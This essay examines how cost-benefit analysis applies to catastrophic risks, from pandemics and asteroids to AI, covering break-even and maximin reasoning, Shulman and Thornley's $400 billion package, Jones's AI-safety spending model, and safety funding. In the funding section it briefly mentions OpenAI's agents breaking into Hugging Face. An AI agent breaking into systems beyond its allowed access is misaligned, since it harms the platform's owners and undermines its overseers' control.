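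All seven catastrophes pass their separate tests, so an analyst who considered them one at a time would pay to avert them all. Calculations from the paper's figures show that, with η at 2, averting the best set is worth as much as a 29% rise in consumption, while averting all seven is worth as much as a 27% rise. With η at 4, the figures are 51% and 48%. On these numbers, an analyst who ignored the interaction between catastrophes would still get most of the available benefit, and doing nothing would be a far worse mistake.

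The interaction disappears if η is 1 or if both costs and benefits change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck think it is more reasonable to model them as changes in the level. The American Economic Association's *The strange economics of global disasters* (2015) reported that practitioners had not adopted the approach, which is unsurprising because it requires an account of every possible disaster.

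### Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 model mostly covers catastrophes that leave survivors poorer. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) model events such as pandemics, which kill some people and leave the others' consumption unchanged. They convert deaths into lost consumption using the value of a statistical life, which they set at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. If η is 2, a death counts the same as an 87.5% fall in one person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

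The economists then estimated that people would pay about 10% of consumption for ever to eliminate pandemics like the influenza of 1918–19, if one came every 50 years on average. About 40% of that figure was due to the background risk of deep recessions. It rose to 18% if such pandemics came twice as often and recessions did more damage overall. The economists accept that official values of life may overstate the total when very many people die. Even with a value of life of two or three times lifetime consumption, they found that people would pay between 4% and 9% of consumption, far more than governments spend.

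The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds here, because the dead and the living have different levels of consumption, so the analyst has to calculate welfare separately for each combination of measures. Extending the model to extinction would be harder still. In the model, some value remains after a death partly because of what people leave to their heirs, and extinction leaves no heirs.

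### Probabilities that nobody has counted

Both problems arise even when the analyst has a probability to work with. For floods and storms, long records provide one. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck had to rely on the opinions of a few writers. They used an annual probability of 4% and cite another author who suggested 7%. There is no record of human extinction, and there could not be one.

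Expected-loss calculations treat a guessed probability the same as an observed frequency. A 1% chance based on a thousand years of observations and a 1% chance that someone thought plausible give the same expected loss, although new evidence could easily change the second tenfold. A cost-benefit analysis also needs an estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk, which is harder to judge than the risk itself. Experts who disagree about whether a risk is 1% or 10% are unlikely to agree on whether a programme would lower it by 0.01 percentage points.

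One response is to use break-even analysis, as with the flood wall, but to solve for the change in probability. A $10 billion American programme against engineered pandemics would cost $29 for each of 340 million residents. If each death avoided is valued at $14.1m, the programme breaks even when it lowers every resident's risk of dying by about 1 in 480,000. If the chance of an extinction-level pandemic during the life of the programme is 1 in 10,000, the programme has to eliminate about 2% of that risk. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it has to eliminate 21%. If the chance is 1 in a million, even eliminating the risk completely would not justify the cost on those grounds.

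Considering smaller disasters can sometimes show whether a programme's benefits would cover its costs. The programme breaks even if it prevents 709 deaths on average, from pandemics of any size. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, so lowering the chance of another such pandemic by 0.07 percentage points would be enough. Past pandemics give some guide to how often those occur.

Where no such comparison exists, break-even analysis can give false confidence. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 480,000 and 1 in 48 million, and an advocate can always claim that a programme surely achieves the first. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once oversaw American regulation, has defended the technique on the condition that officials can name a lower or upper bound for the missing number. Without one, they cannot tell whether the programme breaks even.

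### Guarding against the worst outcome

When officials cannot put any probability on a danger, they can follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Sunstein rejects maximin as a general rule because people following it would spend almost anything to avoid remote dangers. But in his 2020 article *Maximin*, he argued that it can make sense when the probabilities are truly unknown, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and preventing that outcome does not cost too much.

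To apply the last condition, officials need at least a vague idea of how likely the danger is to be real. Consider a danger that would do 1,000 units of harm if it were real, and a measure that would prevent it for 10. Doing nothing could cost 1,000, and acting costs 10 at most, so maximin favours acting, and would still do so if the measure cost 900. But at a cost of 10 the measure is worthwhile only if the danger has at least a 1% chance of being real, and at a cost of 900 the chance must be at least 90%. Deciding whether a cost is "too much" therefore brings officials back to break-even analysis.

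A related rule, minimax regret, gives more weight to cost. For each option, officials work out the most they could lose compared with the best choice, and they pick the option where this regret is smallest. If the harm is 1,000 and the measure costs 10, the greatest possible regret is 10 from acting and 990 from doing nothing, so under this rule they should act. If the measure costs 900, the greatest regret is 900 from acting and 100 from doing nothing, so they should not. The rule therefore favors acting whenever the cost is below half the harm, which is the same as assuming the danger has an even chance of being real. This is an odd assumption for a threat that most people consider unlikely, and officials who use the rule may make it without meaning to.

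Both rules also require that the worst case can occur only without the precaution. If the precaution could also lead to disaster, for instance by delaying a defence against another threat, maximin may give no useful guidance.

### When the answer is usable

A cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe can guide a decision under three conditions. First, the analyst must state an upper limit on the loss, and the conclusion should hold under a reasonable change in that limit. Second, there must be enough evidence to tell whether the measure reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more or less than the break-even amount. Third, the analyst must assess the measure together with others that a government might take, at least when their combined cost is a noticeable share of income or when one of them removes a large part of the total danger.

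A measure doesn't have to consist of spending to meet these conditions. A measure with no cost of any kind is in one respect easier to judge than a telescope or a laboratory. Its break-even value is zero, so the analyst has to establish that it lowers the risk, but not by how much.

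## How is the analysis done for protection that a government can buy?

A measure has to lower the risk by enough to justify its cost, so an analyst needs to know both the cost and the reduction in risk. Two published calculations estimate both. Wulfsohn tabulates what it costs to make extinction less likely, and Shulman and Thornley test whether a $400 billion American programme to guard against catastrophes is worth its cost.

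### The cost of 0.01 percentage points

In his article for AI Impacts, Wulfsohn estimated how much the world would have to spend each year from 2015 to 2100 to lower the probability of extinction in that period by 0.01 percentage points. For asteroids, he used a budget of $250m a year from the 2010 report on planetary defence. That budget would cover tracking 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across and testing a way to deflect one.

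If asteroids of the deadliest size, ten kilometres or more, strike once in 100 million years, the chance of one striking within the 86 years is 0.000086%. Wulfsohn assumed that the programme would stop half of these impacts, which would lower the chance by 0.000043 percentage points. The target reduction of 0.01 percentage points is 233 times as large, and scaling up $250m a year by the same factor gives $58.1 billion a year.

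No government could buy a 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk by protecting against these asteroids. The danger they pose is so small that even perfect protection would reduce the risk by less than a hundredth of that amount. Wulfsohn calls the scaled costs hypothetical and gives them only for comparison.

Wulfsohn's figures for climate change took more steps. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman had estimated an 11% chance of at least 6°C of warming if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a 1.2% chance at 500 parts per million. Using cost estimates collected by the United Nations' climate panel, Wulfsohn put the cost of getting from the higher level to the lower at $1.2–3.1 trillion a year. Because 6°C of warming would not necessarily kill everyone, he borrowed a rough estimate from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish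 organisation, that climate change has a 0.01% chance of an "infinite impact" over 200 years, which is close to extinction but not identical to it. He assumed that cutting emissions would reduce this chance in about the same proportion as the chance of 6°C, a reduction of 0.0088 percentage points.

He credited geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, with the same 0.0088 points at a cost of $1–10 billion a year.

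| Measure | Cost per year | Extinction risk removed, 2015–2100 | Yearly cost, scaled to 0.01 points | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection and deflection | $250m | 0.000043 points | $58.1 billion | $6.1m |
| Emission cuts | $1.2–3.1 trillion | 0.0088 points | $1.3–3.5 trillion | $140–370m |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 billion | 0.0088 points | $1.1–11.4 billion | $0.12–1.2m |

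The last column is derived from Wulfsohn's figures, but he did not calculate it himself. It assumes a constant population of 8.2 billion and no discounting. In an average year, the asteroid programme lowers the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 200 million, which saves 41 lives on average. Dividing $250m by 41 gives $6.1m per life. Discounting costs and lives at the same rate would not change the result, because the spending and the protection come in the same years.

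The asteroid programme is worth its cost at the American price of $14.1m per death avoided, but not at an illustrative world average of $3m. Emission cuts are not worth their cost at either price if preventing extinction is their only benefit. Geoengineering is worth its cost at both prices, but this result is the least reliable because Wulfsohn had no separate estimate of how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. He also notes that geoengineering has dangers of its own.

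### Benefits other than preventing extinction

Hardly anyone cuts emissions mainly to prevent extinction. Most spending on asteroids is probably also meant to address smaller impacts, which are far more common. Wulfsohn concluded that an ideal analysis would count only part of these costs as spending to prevent extinction. He expected this problem to be smaller, but still present, for geoengineering, which people regard as a last resort.

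Splitting the cost is difficult because the same telescope finds asteroids of every size. An analyst can instead keep the full cost and add the other benefits. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) gives figures that make this possible. Before the modern surveys, the chance of a strike by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across was about 1 in 5,000 per century. NASA assumed in 1992 that such a strike could kill a quarter of humanity. With today's population, that is 4,100 expected deaths a year, compared with 82 from the asteroids that would kill everyone. If Wulfsohn's $250m programme halved both risks, it would cost about $120,000 per life saved, instead of the $6.1m obtained by counting only the asteroids that would kill everyone.

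Nearly all the measurable benefit of asteroid defence comes from preventing disasters that humanity would survive, at least if the analysis counts only people alive today. An analyst who considered only the risk of extinction could therefore reject a programme that is easily worth its cost.

### From asteroids to AI

Wulfsohn used these costs as a rough guide to the cost for AI because he thought all these dangers might require unprecedented work with sophisticated technology, often on a global scale. He warned that the cost for one danger may be a poor guide to the cost for another, and his table supports this, since the yearly cost of the same reduction varies more than 3,000-fold.

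The benefit of a programme depends partly on how large the risk is before anyone acts. If another threat had a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, a programme that removed a thousandth of that risk would reduce the chance of extinction by 23 times as much as the asteroid programme, which halves a much smaller risk. The asteroid figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of AI safety, even if the two kinds of research are equally difficult.

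Wulfsohn's figures are average costs for complete solutions, including the last and least productive spending. In a neglected field the next dollar probably achieves more than the average, so his figures may overstate the marginal cost of AI safety research. On the other hand, they might be too low because he chose asteroids and climate change for their available data, and people tend to collect data on measures that already look worthwhile.

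Wulfsohn planned a second article on the benefits of preventing extinction. In July 2026, almost ten years later, AI Impacts still described it as forthcoming, and it seems never to have appeared. He therefore completed a cost-effectiveness analysis, but not the cost-benefit analysis he had intended.

### What the asteroid surveys have achieved

Wulfsohn's assumption that half of the impacts could be stopped comes from *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007), which estimates the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid strike. Matheny counted future generations, assuming a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years. On that assumption, a $20 billion system that halved a one-in-a-million risk over a century would cost $2.50 per year of life saved. If humanity had only 1,000 years left, it would cost $4,000 per year of life saved.

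Both figures are well below what governments pay for medical treatment. Shulman and Thornley object to using official thresholds when all future generations are counted, again because most voters would not accept the resulting spending.

Newberry updated Matheny's work using the surveys' actual costs and results. By 2021 they had cost about $600m, though he warns that this figure may leave out some costs. Astronomers had tracked over 95% of nearby asteroids at least one kilometre across, and very probably all of those above ten kilometres.

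An asteroid survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid on course for Earth and people can then deflect it or prepare for the impact. Newberry therefore multiplied three numbers: the 1 in 5,000 chance that a one-to-ten-kilometre asteroid would strike within a century, the 1.9 billion people it might kill, and a 1 in 20 chance that early warning would prevent those deaths. The 1 in 20 figure is a placeholder, which he describes as a minimum. The product is an expected 19,000 lives saved, at about $31,600 each.

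Astronomers found no such asteroid on a collision course, so the estimated chance of a strike in the next century fell to about 1 in 120,000 for asteroids of one to ten kilometres, and from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million for larger ones. With the lower risk, Wulfsohn's $250m programme would cost about $900m per life saved if it protected only against extinction.

Newberry estimated that finding the remaining asteroids above one kilometre would cost $1.2 billion, or about $75,000 per life. That figure leaves out the 1 in 20 chance of making use of the warning. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, 48 times the figure for the earlier surveys, because the new work costs twice as much and addresses a danger one twenty-fourth as likely. An official who judged the next survey by the average success of past ones would badly overestimate its value.

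The further work still passes a threshold of $3m per life if everyone in the world counts. If only Americans count, it costs about $37m per life, which is above the threshold of $14.1m. It would pass if the chance of making use of a warning were at least 13%. That chance has probably risen since Newberry wrote, because NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid in September 2022 and measurably changed its orbit. But that asteroid was only about 160 metres across, and one a kilometre across has more than 200 times the volume.

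Current surveys concentrate on smaller asteroids. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of those above 140 metres. NASA is building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor to find most of the rest, and in 2022 it set the budget at $1.2 billion. Asteroids of this size threaten regions rather than humanity as a whole, so the main justification for these surveys has to be the local disasters they might prevent. Comets are harder to find because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, but Newberry puts the risk from large comets at about the same level as the risk from the remaining large asteroids.

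### A $400 billion package

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley analysed a much broader programme. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, steps against nuclear war, and research into AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so its calculation covers many disasters short of extinction. It uses published estimates to put the risk of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% over the next decade. It assumes that a package of protective measures would lower this risk by 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth.

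| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person dies in a catastrophe | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion | 5/9 |
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, on average | × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | × $7m | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

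The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even without counting people born later.

Shulman and Thornley chose unfavourable values for several of these inputs. They used the lowest official value per life and a high discount rate, and they assumed that the government pays everything at the start but gets no protection until the end of the decade. They also did not count foreign lives or smaller disasters. With their preferred inputs (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8m per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

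Most of the difference between 1.6 and 20 comes from the reduction in risk, the input with the least evidence. The higher value per life raises the benefit by about 70% and the lower discount rate by nearly 50%, but raising the reduction from 0.1 points to 0.5 multiplies it by five. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 figure by asking readers to picture a very large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That may well be true, but picturing the worlds only makes the claim more vivid and adds no evidence for it. With the other inputs unchanged, the package breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points.

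### Parts that may fail

Even if the total is right, a government shouldn't necessarily buy the whole package. Some parts may cost more than they are worth, especially when the overall benefit is only 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley list what goes into the total, so readers can calculate how much each part would have to reduce the risk to break even.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Break-even reduction, unfavourable inputs | Break-even reduction, preferred price and discount rate |
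|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the 2023 federal budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion | 0.027 points | 0.011 points |
| Network to detect new pathogens | $122.4 billion | 0.019 points | 0.008 points |
| Larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 points | 0.00005 points |
| Steps against nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.0006 points |
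| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.0006 points |

These costs add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley rounded up to $400 billion. About 94% of the money goes to biological threats, although they rely on estimates in which AI poses a higher risk than engineered pandemics.

Suppose the nuclear and AI parts together removed 0.08 points and the biological parts only 0.02. The whole package would still be worth $646 billion. But the biological parts would cost $300 billion and bring only $129 billion in benefits, so the government would do better to leave them out.

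One measure can also change how much another reduces the risk. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, engineered pathogens pose a 1% existential risk. Safer research and a detection network would each halve it. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point for the same money. Adding up their separate effects would overstate the total reduction by a quarter of a point.

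Thornley has replied that the main calculation uses very cautious inputs, and that he thinks each part would plausibly pass with more reasonable ones. The last column of the table partly supports him, because every threshold falls by about 60%. But Shulman and Thornley do not estimate each part's effect separately, and without those estimates nobody can say which parts pass.

Shulman and Thornley have a better answer for the pandemic measures, which cost about $30 billion a year. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 1%, so the measures would need to prevent about a fifth of them to justify their cost. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable,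 and epidemiologists can at least compare that claim with experience. However, this comparison also covers the biological measures as a group, and the detection network could still fail the test if assessed alone.

### Steps that cost almost nothing

Several of the package's nuclear measures involve little or no purchasing. Shulman and Thornley suggest taking American land-based missiles off high alert, promising to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, agreeing not to launch cyberattacks on other countries' nuclear control systems, and reviving a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles. They allow up to $10 billion for all the nuclear measures and acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects.

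The $10 billion covers salaries, inspections and equipment, but not any loss of security if, for example, a rival became more willing to attack because American missiles took longer to launch. There might be no such loss, or even a gain in security if the delay makes an accidental war less likely. This can't be determined from a budget, so the calculation is much less complete for these steps than for a vaccine programme of the same price.

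### Why the method suits purchases

The budget for telescopes or vaccines is a good first estimate of what society gives up to pay for them. The same money could buy medicines or roads, or the government could cut taxes and let people spend it as they chose. Most of these alternatives have market prices, so a dollar spent on asteroid defence represents the same loss as a dollar spent on the flood wall. The analyst does not have to estimate the value of a lost military option or an abandoned experiment.

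The analysis is also simpler because one government can pay for these measures without anyone else's consent. NASA can search for asteroids whatever Russia or China does, so an analyst doesn't have to predict whether they will keep a promise. The drawback of acting alone is that most of the people protected live elsewhere. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a $1 trillion measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their unfavourable inputs, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Britain, with about 69 million people, could not justify even the original package by itself. The package would cost roughly £300 billion and save about 38,000 British lives on average, worth £76 billion at £2m each.

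Officials can also buy more or less of most of these measures. They can survey asteroids down to one kilometre across and stop, or continue down to 140 metres, and they can monitor wastewater in ten cities before deciding whether to expand to a hundred. At each stage they can compare the extra cost with the extra protection, because further expansion may not be worthwhile even when the programme has been good value on average.

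None of this makes the reduction in risk easier to estimate. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs add up to within about 20% of their rounded total, but their two figures for the package's effect differ by a factor of five. Officials who know the budget can still work out how large the effect has to be to justify the spending.

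## Can research into AI safety be analysed as an expenditure?

Shulman and Thornley's package included up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but they did not estimate how much that money alone would reduce risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) instead asks what share of its income a country should spend on making AI safer, given the value of the lives at stake.

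Jones starts by comparing AI with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI will be at least that dangerous over the next decade. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the comparison mainly shows that people will give up a lot to avoid dying.

### The model

In Jones's model, people have an income y. They spend x on making AI safer and consume the rest, c. After T years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability that it does is δ(x), which falls as x rises. People choose x to make this total as large as possible:

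u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u(c) is their welfare from consumption now, V is their welfare from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β is a discount factor. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in chances of survival. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, that condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

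The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption.

As a rough example, Jones guesses that the elasticity of risk with respect to spending is 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999%. An American life valued at $10m is worth about 180 times yearly consumption per person ($56,000). Multiplying the elasticity of 0.01 by the 1% risk and by 180 gives 1.8%, so Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

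In practice the elasticity changes as spending grows, so the full model uses a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ (xi), the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on it. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and the danger arrives in ten years. He gives no weight to future generations.

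| Case | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

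Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP is the willingness to pay to get rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of income. It is 0.6 in the baseline, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if research were much less effective than Jones supposes, since dividing ξ by five reduces the product to 0.6.

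### Ten years of costs

The baseline result in the March 2025 version of the paper fails an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a person's remaining life after those ten years at about 120 years of income, so this reduction is worth 0.4 years of income, about a quarter of the cost.

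The cause appears to be a units error. Jones multiplies the effect of spending by T, because people spend for T years, but he counts only one year's cost. With the full cost included, T cancels out of the test for zero spending. The baseline product is then 0.3 (0.42 without his approximations), and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero in every other case in the table except the last, where it is still about 5% of GDP a year. By a rough calculation, it would be zero in more than four in five of his simulations.

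The corrected model does favour spending if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year, the same figure that Jones reports for a risk of 1%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can keep his conclusion. But Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noted in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that answers to such surveys can depend on how the questions are framed. He added that critics have argued that this one starts from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

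The rough case needs the same correction. In Lashkari's dollar version, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, and an elasticity of 0.01 then justifies spending $1,000 per person over the whole period. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year for the United States, or about 0.1% of GDP. By comparison, 1.8% of GDP would be about $560 billion a year.

Jones has continued to recommend more spending. In the abstract of the published chapter, he writes that spending at least 1% of GDP annually is justified in most of the scenarios he considered. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This second claim is weaker and could be true even if 1% of GDP is far too much, but it depends on how effective the spending is.

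### An assumed effect

Jones could not have measured ξ, because no country has spent a year's GDP on AI safety. In his simulations, he lets it take any value from 0 to 0.99 with equal probability. This assumes roughly even odds that spending a year's GDP would remove more than half of the removable risk, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance.

Jones also takes the development of AI as given, though in an earlier paper he asked whether its benefits justify the danger. Lashkari doubted that safety spending and AI development can be separated, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. If a safety team's findings lead a company to delay a product by a year, the cost includes both the team's budget and whatever customers would have gained from the product in that year. An analyst can treat safety research purely as an expenditure only if it leaves the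 pace of development roughly unchanged.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the effect of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he supposes that a problem stays unsolved until total spending reaches some threshold, and is then completely solved. An analyst who does not know even the order of magnitude of the threshold might consider it as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. If x is the lowest plausible threshold and y the highest, then

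chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Under this formula, every doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success. If the threshold lies somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion, each doubling adds 10 percentage points. The first doubling costs $1 billion, while doubling from $256 billion costs another $256 billion. An extra dollar therefore adds more to the chance of success when total spending is low.

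Once researchers have spent $10 billion without success, the analyst can rule out every threshold below that, which raises the chance that the next billion will solve the problem from 1.4% to 2.1%.

The model has limits that matter for AI. If the problem might be impossible to solve, the analyst has to multiply the result by the probability that it can be solved. If part of the work has a known minimum size, early spending has no chance of solving the problem. This could apply to AI safety if researchers can't do some of the work until more advanced systems exist.

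AI safety is also a collection of problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field should show roughly the same pattern of diminishing returns whether researchers choose the best problems first or the easiest. He assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others, which is questionable for AI safety. Solving many small problems might do little good if developers still could not control a system much more capable than themselves.

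To convert a chance of success into money, Cotton-Barratt uses the formula

benefit per dollar = B × p ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of having a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success before total spending rises from z to y. His example is nuclear fusion. With a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year and an even chance of success before total spending has risen a hundredfold, each dollar brings benefits of $22.

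That formula measures the value of finding a solution sooner. It does not carry over directly to extinction, because a method of controlling AI is useless if it arrives after the disaster. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, therefore adds a deadline. He compares safety work for a world in which AI reaches roughly human level within 20 years with work for a world in which it takes 20 to 70 years. The median estimate from his colleagues was that early arrival was about a fifth as likely as late arrival. But they also expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total, so an extra dollar would achieve less there. Together with a smaller adjustment for how well researchers can foresee what will be useful, these estimates made work on early arrival about three times as valuable as work on late arrival. If extra work now also attracts more work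 later, work on late arrival is instead about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

These are comparisons between two ways of reducing the same risk. Cotton-Barratt chose them because he did not know how to weigh a reduction in existential risk against ordinary goods, which a cost-benefit analysis has to do.

### Research that only improves knowledge

Some safety research can reduce risk only by helping people choose better measures, because it doesn't itself make any system safer. For example, a team may test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or estimate how likely a particular kind of accident is.

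Decision analysts call the most that a person should pay for such knowledge its value of information. They usually calculate it in money or welfare, but published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids choosing one by using cost-effectiveness. His formula, slightly simplified, is

value of research = C × (risk removed after research ÷ risk removed before) − D

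where C is the cost of the measure that officials would have chosen without the research, and D is the cost of the measure they choose with it.

Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend on one of two safety programmes. The first would certainly lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The second has a 50% chance of lowering it by 0.02 points, if a certain theory is right, and would otherwise do nothing. Without research, both programmes lower the risk by 0.01 points on average. If research could settle whether the theory is right, the government could choose the better programme and get an average of 0.015 points. At the first programme's price of $10 billion per 0.01 points, the extra 0.005 points would cost $5 billion, so the research is worth up to that much. If the government would choose the first programme whatever the research found, the research would be worth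 nothing to it.

Barrett's example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids ($7.5 billion) with stockpiling a year's food for everyone in the world ($1.8 trillion). If the analysis covers only impacts from space, asteroid defence is almost certainly the better buy, and perfect information is worth $400 million. If it also covers nuclear war, when the food would also help, stockpiling has an 80% chance of being better, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. Research is worth more in the second case largely because the risk of nuclear war is very uncertain.

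The risk from AI is at least as uncertain, which suggests that studying it could be very valuable, though Barrett did not apply the method to AI. His figures are upper limits because real research never removes all doubt. He also notes that no single well-funded body has reducing catastrophic risk as its main goal. A test showing that an AI system is dangerous is worth little if the people who could withdraw the system ignore the result.

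### What funders spend

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The most useful recent figures are in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists the main grantmakers. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025, and the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion. Its entries for all funders total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

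The total is also too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, with much of the money meant for health research and for easing AI's effects on jobs and children. Even its "A.I. resilience" programme covers safer products for young users and preparation for natural epidemics, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

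However, the total leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Individual public grants can still be small. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects in a British-led programme receive up to $165,000 a year each.

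The result depends heavily on how much spending is assumed to reduce the risk. The table gives three guesses at the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, assuming that spending is roughly $1.8 billion. Each row assumes a 1% risk over ten years and values the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, without discounting. The last row uses the method for problems of unknown difficulty. It assumes an even chance that a solution arrives before total spending has risen a thousandfold, and that a solution would remove the whole risk.

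| Basis of the guess | Elasticity | Benefit of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline curve | 0.0002 | $0.40 |
| Jones's rough case | 0.01 | $19 |
| Cotton-Barratt's method | 0.07 | $130 |

Jones's two guesses differ by a factor of 50, although he presents the rough case as the more cautious one. They differ because his curve makes each of the first billion dollars about as productive as each of the next hundred billion, whereas early spending is much more productive in the rough case and in Cotton-Barratt's method. Higher early productivity is more plausible for a small field, because researchers can still choose the most promising projects, but no measurement supports any of these numbers.

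### Does the money buy results?

Grants pay for identifiable work. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant. FAR.AI, another research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its new funding would significantly expand its research.

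The link between money and research output is loose, however. *A genealogy of AI safety* compared grants with research attention and found that the two rarely came at the same time. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, the money came before the publications. Grants are only one source of support, so these figures don't show that funding is useless, but they suggest that we can't infer the amount of research from the size of the grants.

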